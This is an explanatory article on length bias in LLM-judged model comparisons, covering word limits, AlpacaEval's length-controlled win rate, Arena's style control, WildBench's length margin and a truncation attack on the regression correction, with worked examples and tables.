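The number in the instruction can decide which model wins, even if both models always comply. Suppose model A knows four relevant points and explains each in 20 words, while model B knows eight but needs 30 words for each. With L as the limit, the number of complete points in a response is

A: min(4, ⌊L / 20⌋)

B: min(8, ⌊L / 30⌋)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. At 80 words, A includes four points and B two. At 120 words, both include four, and at 240 words B includes eight while A still has only four. If all points are equally important and the judge prefers the response with more of them, A wins at 80 words and B at 240. The shorter limit rewards economical writing and the longer one rewards broad knowledge. An evaluator who reports only one of these results gives an incomplete picture.

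Published results show a similar reversal with a different cause. GPT-4o had a higher raw win rate than Llama 3 70B on the ordinary AlpacaEval (51.3% to 33.2%) but scored lower on AlpacaEval-LI. GPT-4o lost its lead mainly by exceeding the length limit, so the reversal doesn't show that Llama wrote better short answers.

A length limit is best based on where people will use the answers. If a phone screen shows 120 words without scrolling, 120 words is a defensible limit even though some answers will be worse, because users face the same restriction. If there is no such restriction, the evaluator can start from the shortest answer that is still complete.

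*ConCISE* (2025) defines an answer as concise if removing any words would harm its meaning or accuracy. The method has a language model shorten an answer in three ways: selecting parts of it, summarizing it in new words, and deleting unnecessary words. Another prompt then checks whether the shorter versions keep the meaning and all important names and details. The more the model can remove, the less concise the original answer was.

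An evaluator could set a limit by applying this procedure to a good reference answer for each prompt. If the shortest adequate version has 90 words, a limit of 60 would force every model to leave out something necessary, while a limit of 110 would allow some variation in style. The reference answer has to be complete before the evaluator shortens it. The 21-word cleaning instructions in the bleach example are concise by this definition, since removing words would damage them, but they contain no warning.

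The same procedure shows which prompts need more words than a common limit allows. If the shortest complete answers to four prompts have 30, 70, 90 and 240 words, a common limit of 100 words is enough for the first three. The evaluator could raise the limit for the fourth prompt, leave that prompt out, or keep it and report its results separately as a test of how well models choose what to include when a complete answer doesn't fit.

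Testing several limits shows how much the result depends on the limit chosen. The evaluator might use 0.75, 1, 1.5 and 2 times the length of the shortest complete answer, and report the violation rate and the compliant win rate for each. If one model leads at every limit, the exact limit is unimportant. If the lead changes between 1 and 1.5, the evaluator should report that instead of averaging the results into one score. The evaluator should also choose the limits before running the comparison, since a developer who has already seen the results could publish only the limit at which its own model wins.

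## Do length limits work better than a statistical correction?

A statistical correction leaves the responses unchanged and adjusts the win rate after judging. This avoids the main drawbacks of a length limit, because no model has to count words or drop a warning to make its answer fit. But the evaluator has to estimate how the judge would have ruled on responses that the models never wrote. The two approaches measure different things, so they can rank two models differently without either being wrong.

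### How the length-controlled win rate works

Dubois and colleagues take the ordinary AlpacaEval verdicts and fit a logistic regression, which turns a sum of several terms into a probability. For model m, baseline b and instruction x, the predicted probability that the judge prefers the model's response is

p = logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x ]

where logistic(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)). The three terms stand for the model, the length and the instruction:

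- θ is general strength.
- d is the length of the model's response minus that of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The function tanh makes the effect level off. When a difference doubles from one standard deviation to two, tanh only rises from 0.76 to 0.96.
- γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and ψ describes how a model's results vary with that difficulty. This term makes the other estimates more precise.

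To get the length-controlled win rate, the evaluator sets the length term to zero, as if d were 0 on every prompt, and averages the resulting probabilities:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × E_x[ logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x ) ]

Here is an invented example with two prompts, where θ_m − θ_b is −0.4 and φ is 1:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model term | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Instruction term | +0.50 | −0.50 |
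| Extra length, in standard deviations | 1 | 2 |
| Length term | +0.76 | +0.96 |
| Predicted probability of a win | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Probability with the length term at zero | 0.52 | 0.29 |

The average falls from 61% to 41%, so a model that seemed better than the baseline now seems worse. The result still behaves like a win rate, so swapping the model and the baseline would turn 41% into 59%.

Dubois and colleagues estimated γ_x once, from all the models on the leaderboard, and then fitted θ, φ and ψ separately for each model so that adding a new model wouldn't change the older scores. Each model's estimated length effect therefore depends on how much the difference in length between its responses and the baseline's varies across prompts. If a model's responses were always about four standard deviations longer than the baseline's, tanh would be close to 1 on every prompt, and the regression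 could hardly separate the model's quality from the effect of its length.

### Results on AlpacaEval

In 2024, Dubois and colleagues applied the correction to models' concise, usual and detailed answers.

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: corrected | Usual: raw | Usual: corrected | Detailed: raw | Detailed: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
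| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |

The normalized standard deviation across the three prompts fell from about 25% to 10%, but the improvement in percentage points varied by model. The gap between GPT-4 Turbo's highest and lowest scores shrank from 41.4 points to 9.7, and Mixtral's almost disappeared. Claude 2.1's shrank only from 15.2 to 12.1, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's grew from 5.4 to 6.2. The relative spread still fell for these two models because their corrected scores are higher. Some of the remaining gap may reflect real differences in quality, since a concise answer can leave out something useful.

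The correction changed the leaderboard a great deal. Before it, Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, an open model based on Mistral, had a win rate of 34.9% with best-of-16 sampling, compared with 15.8% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Its responses were more than twice as long as GPT-4's. After the correction, the open model scored 30.0% and GPT-4 scored 30.2%. Proprietary models generally rose, and the largest drops in rank were among open models trained on preferences, which fits the suspicion that some developers had benefited from the judge's length bias.

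### What does agreement with Chatbot Arena prove?

The best-known evidence for the correction is that it brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's. Across 38 models on both leaderboards, the Spearman correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The p-value for the difference was 0.07, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The larger problem is that people who vote on Arena also favour longer answers, and the site had no correction for length when Dubois and colleagues made this comparison. If their correction removed the whole effect of length from the LLM judge's ranking, that ranking should have moved away from Arena's, which still included the effect. The correction could improve the agreement only if the judge preferred longer answers more strongly than the voters did, or if length had little effect on Arena's ranking.

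Suppose some amount of extra length adds 0.2 to the sum inside the logistic function for Arena's voters and 0.6 for the judge. The raw win rate overstates the voters' preference for length by 0.4, and the corrected one understates it by 0.2. The correction improves agreement with the voters, but keeping a third of the length effect would improve it more. A higher correlation is good evidence that the judge overvalued length compared with the voters, but it doesn't establish that the corrected score measures quality apart from length.

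It also doesn't establish that the voters' preferences track quality. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that LLM judges' preferences don't correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. But Remeli and Hardt's preference rankings did track accuracy on most of their benchmarks.

### Arena's style control

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, later adopted a similar correction for its own rankings. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the site at the time, introduced it in August 2024 under the name "style control". Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the method. They add four differences between the two answers to the Bradley-Terry model: token length and the numbers of Markdown headers, bold passages and lists. With β for a model's strength,

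P(A beats B) = logistic( β_A − β_B + γ_1 z_1 + γ_2 z_2 + γ_3 z_3 + γ_4 z_4 )

The length difference is relative to the total length of the pair:

z_1 = (tokens in A − tokens in B) / (tokens in A + tokens in B)

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this scale, and answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. AlpacaEval's formula treats these differences as equal because both are 20 tokens. Arena's method also estimates one length effect from all the votes, while AlpacaEval estimates a separate one for each model. Arena can therefore correct the score of a model that is always wordy, but only by assuming that extra length helps every model equally.

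With style control, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. The LLM judges in Soumik's study mostly reacted more strongly to Markdown than to length, so the effects that Arena measured for people can't be assumed to apply to a benchmark with an LLM judge.

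Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational. If a model explains its reasoning step by step, its answer may be longer and better. The regression can then count some of the improvement as an effect of length and subtract it from the model's score. Li and colleagues planned randomized trials to measure the effect of length directly.

Arena still uses this approach. Its *FAQ* describes the ratings as a Bradley-Terry model with extra features for style control. Arena has since added more features, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In May 2026, it began to count votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats with one model. In these comparisons, voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same organization as the model used earlier in the chat. Arena added a term for each bias. It has also extended the method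 to the sentiment of answers, where it again warns that unobserved confounders may remain.

One exception is Arena's search leaderboard, which switched to plain Bradley-Terry by default in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. A correction fitted to one kind of task may therefore be wrong for another.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes another leaderboard of this type, based on votes that users cast during their normal chats. The leaderboard controls for length, Markdown and loading time, and the report's analysis found that users strongly preferred certain lengths and formats.

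### Five ways to compare the same two models

Each way of handling length has a different estimand, which is the exact quantity a measurement is meant to estimate. Suppose an evaluator compares models A and B on 70 open questions and 30 factual ones. On the open questions, A writes 300 words and puts its conclusion last, while B writes 150 words and puts its conclusion first. On the factual questions, both write about 60 words. The figures are invented and give A's win rate against B.

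| Method | What the win rate estimates | Open questions | Factual questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | Who wins with the responses as written | 70% | 55% | 65.5% |
| Statistical correction | Who would win if the lengths had been equal and all else the same | 60% | 55% | 58.5% |
| Length-matched pairs | Who wins where the lengths happen to be similar | No pairs left | 55% | 55.0% |
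| Length instruction (150 words) | Who writes better when told the limit | 45% | 55% | 48.0% |
| Truncation at 150 words | Whose first 150 words are better | 25% | 55% | 34.0% |

A is ahead with the correction and matched pairs, and behind with the length instruction and truncation. All five results can be accurate. A gives better answers when its length isn't limited, but it is poor at condensing them and its openings are weak. B is the better choice for an app that displays only the first 150 words of a response, even though the corrected win rate favours A.

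The condition "all else the same" is the hardest to interpret, because a 300-word answer with eight useful points can't be cut to 150 words and keep the same points, explanations and style. Dubois and colleagues treat the corrected score as an estimate of the model's direct effect on the verdict, meaning the part that doesn't pass through length. This effect is well defined in a causal model, but there may be no actual text that corresponds to it. With a length instruction, the judge reads real 150-word answers, and the result depends partly on how well each model writes them.

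*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* reports a case in which the two methods rank models differently. GPT-4o scores higher than Llama 3 70B on the length-controlled win rate, 57.5% to 34.4%, but lower on AlpacaEval-LI, mainly because it exceeded the length limit more often. Each ranking is correct for the quantity it estimates, but only AlpacaEval-LI includes a penalty for exceeding the limit.

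### Can a change of length still move the corrected score?

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* also tested whether a developer can raise a model's length-controlled win rate by changing the length of its responses. The researchers trained a version of Llama 3 8B to obey length limits, then scaled the limits in its prompts up or down. Its length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%, depending on the scaling. At the best length, it scored about as well as Mistral Medium. The original Llama 3 8B scored 22.9%.

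A six-point range matters when it separates one model from another on the leaderboard. The paper concludes that developers can still manipulate the correction. However, the instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their length. A model limited to a few dozen words will leave out useful points, and a corrected score should fall when an answer gets worse. The correction is clearly at fault only if the score changes while the quality of the content, judged at equal length, stays the same. The best of several settings also benefits from chance, because a win rate near 26% on 805 prompts has a standard error of up to about 1.5 points.

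*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* makes a stronger criticism, concluding that adjusting for length afterwards is unreliable. In its human study of GPT-4 Turbo's answers, the length-controlled win rate was far from people's preferences. The table gives win rates in percent. The last column shows the results when people compared the answers with AdapAlpaca's length-matched baselines.

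| Prompt | People, usual baseline | Length-controlled win rate | People, matched baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.81 | 35.16 | 29.56 |
| Detailed | 61.61 | 54.13 | 56.02 |
| Enhanced | 66.70 | 49.37 | 58.88 |

The corrected win rate differs by an average of 16.4 points from human verdicts in comparisons with the usual baseline. But those people compared answers of unequal length, and their preferences included any effect of length. The correction is meant to remove that effect, so it should score concise answers higher than people did and detailed ones lower. All three differences are in that direction.

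People's verdicts on length-matched answers are a fairer standard. The corrected win rate differs from them by 5.7 points on average, while the judge's raw win rates for the same answers differ by 11.6 points, so the correction roughly halves the error on these three rows. This is a rough check, because the lengths are only loosely matched and the matched baselines have different content.

The correction's result for the enhanced prompt is more concerning. People preferred that prompt's answers slightly more often than the detailed ones with either baseline, but the correction put them 4.8 points behind. It may have removed some real quality along with the length. AdapAlpaca's own win rates were within about 1 point of people's, but both sets of win rates used the same matched baselines, which made close agreement easier.

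### Rules between a limit and a regression

Some rules adjust for length without a hard cap or a full regression. One is used in WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from real users by Lin and colleagues (2024). The judge can call a response much better, slightly better, tied, slightly worse or much worse. If the winner is only slightly better and is more than K characters longer than the loser, the result becomes a tie. "Much better" verdicts are unaffected by length. With K at 500, a slight win over a 1,200-character response becomes a tie if the winner has 1,800 characters, but stands if it has 1,600.

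The rule is easy to apply to existing verdicts, and it corrects for length most where the judge is least certain. But it can overcorrect, because it never cancels a win for the shorter response. Suppose a judge has no length bias and two equally good models each win half the comparisons, always slightly, but one model always writes 600 characters more. The rule turns the wordier model's wins into ties and keeps the other model's wins, so the other model comes out ahead even though it is no better.

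A fixed margin also suits some lengths better than others. An extra 500 characters, or roughly 80 words, could triple the length of a brief answer but would barely lengthen a long report. A developer who knows the margin can also aim for just under 500 extra characters.

Dubois and colleagues tested two other simple corrections. One, the length-balanced win rate, averages a model's win rate on prompts where its response is longer than the baseline's and its win rate on prompts where it is shorter. Suppose a model's responses are longer on 700 prompts, where it wins 60%, and shorter on 105, where it wins 30%. Its raw win rate is 56%, but its length-balanced win rate is (60 + 30) / 2 = 45%. The result is less stable because the 105 prompts count as much as the other 700.

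The length-normalized win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference. It is simple and worked surprisingly well, but it generally doesn't keep the properties of a win rate, such as equaling 50% when a model is compared with itself.

| Metric | Correlation with Arena | Sensitivity to concise and detailed prompts | Gain from the truncation attack |
|---|---|---|---|
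| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 points |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 points |
| Length-normalized | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 points |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 points |

### How truncation can fool a correction

The last column comes from an attack that exploits the correction. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of GPT-4's responses to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The judge rejected the fragments, so the raw win rate was only 3.7%. But because the model lost whenever its response was very short and won whenever the lengths were similar, a regression without safeguards attributed the losses to shortness and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length.

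To counter this, the published method penalizes large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model before it attributes them to length. The penalty lowered the attack's score to 12.2% and had almost no effect on ordinary models. The attack's corrected score was still more than three times its raw score, but much lower than GPT-4 would have scored with its responses intact. The length-balanced win rate was far more vulnerable because the few good responses could dominate one of its two groups and so count for up to half the score.

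Filtering for length-matched pairs has a similar weakness. A developer could train a model to write answers of typical length on prompts it handles well and of unusual length on prompts it handles badly, so that the filter would discard its likely losses. An automatic loss for exceeding a word limit prevents this because every prompt counts. The developer could still train the model to write up to the limit, but would gain less by doing so.

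### What each method requires

The methods also differ in how much new work they need:

| Method | New responses | New verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Length instruction | Yes | Yes |
| Truncation of existing responses | No | Yes |
| Filtering for length-matched pairs | No | No |
| Statistical correction or length margin | No | No |

An evaluator with an LLM judge can easily pay for new responses and verdicts under a length limit, but getting them may be impossible for logs of user votes. Arena's users have already chosen between two answers, and an evaluator can't ask them to vote again on shorter versions. A statistical correction can use all of these votes, while a filter for length-matched pairs has to discard those where the lengths differ. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* explains that the company has published its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders can also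 check how much the correction changes the ranking.

A statistical correction can easily account for other features besides length. Arena and Scale AI add terms for formatting, position or loading time to the same regression. With a length limit, the evaluator would have to control each of these separately, for example by asking for plain text.

A statistical correction depends more on assumptions than a length limit does. AlpacaEval's formula uses one length effect for each model across all prompts. If extra words help a model on essay questions and hurt it equally on factual ones, the estimated effect could be close to zero, and the correction would leave both distortions in place. An evaluator could fit separate effects for different kinds of prompt, but each estimate would rest on fewer verdicts. The method also needs data from other models. Dubois and colleagues could estimate the difficulty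 of each instruction from more than 120 models, but a company that compares two models on 200 prompts of its own has no such data.

An evaluator can test these assumptions with a small length-instructed sample. The evaluator first uses the ordinary verdicts to predict the win rate at equal length. Both models then answer perhaps 200 of the prompts again within a narrow range, such as 130 to 150 words, and the judge compares the new answers. If the actual win rate is close to the prediction, the correction is probably adequate for those models and prompts. A large gap could mean either that the regression misjudged the effect of length or that one model is better at writing to a limit. Repeating the test with a longer range can help to distinguish the two, because a model that is only bad at condensing should do better when it has more room.
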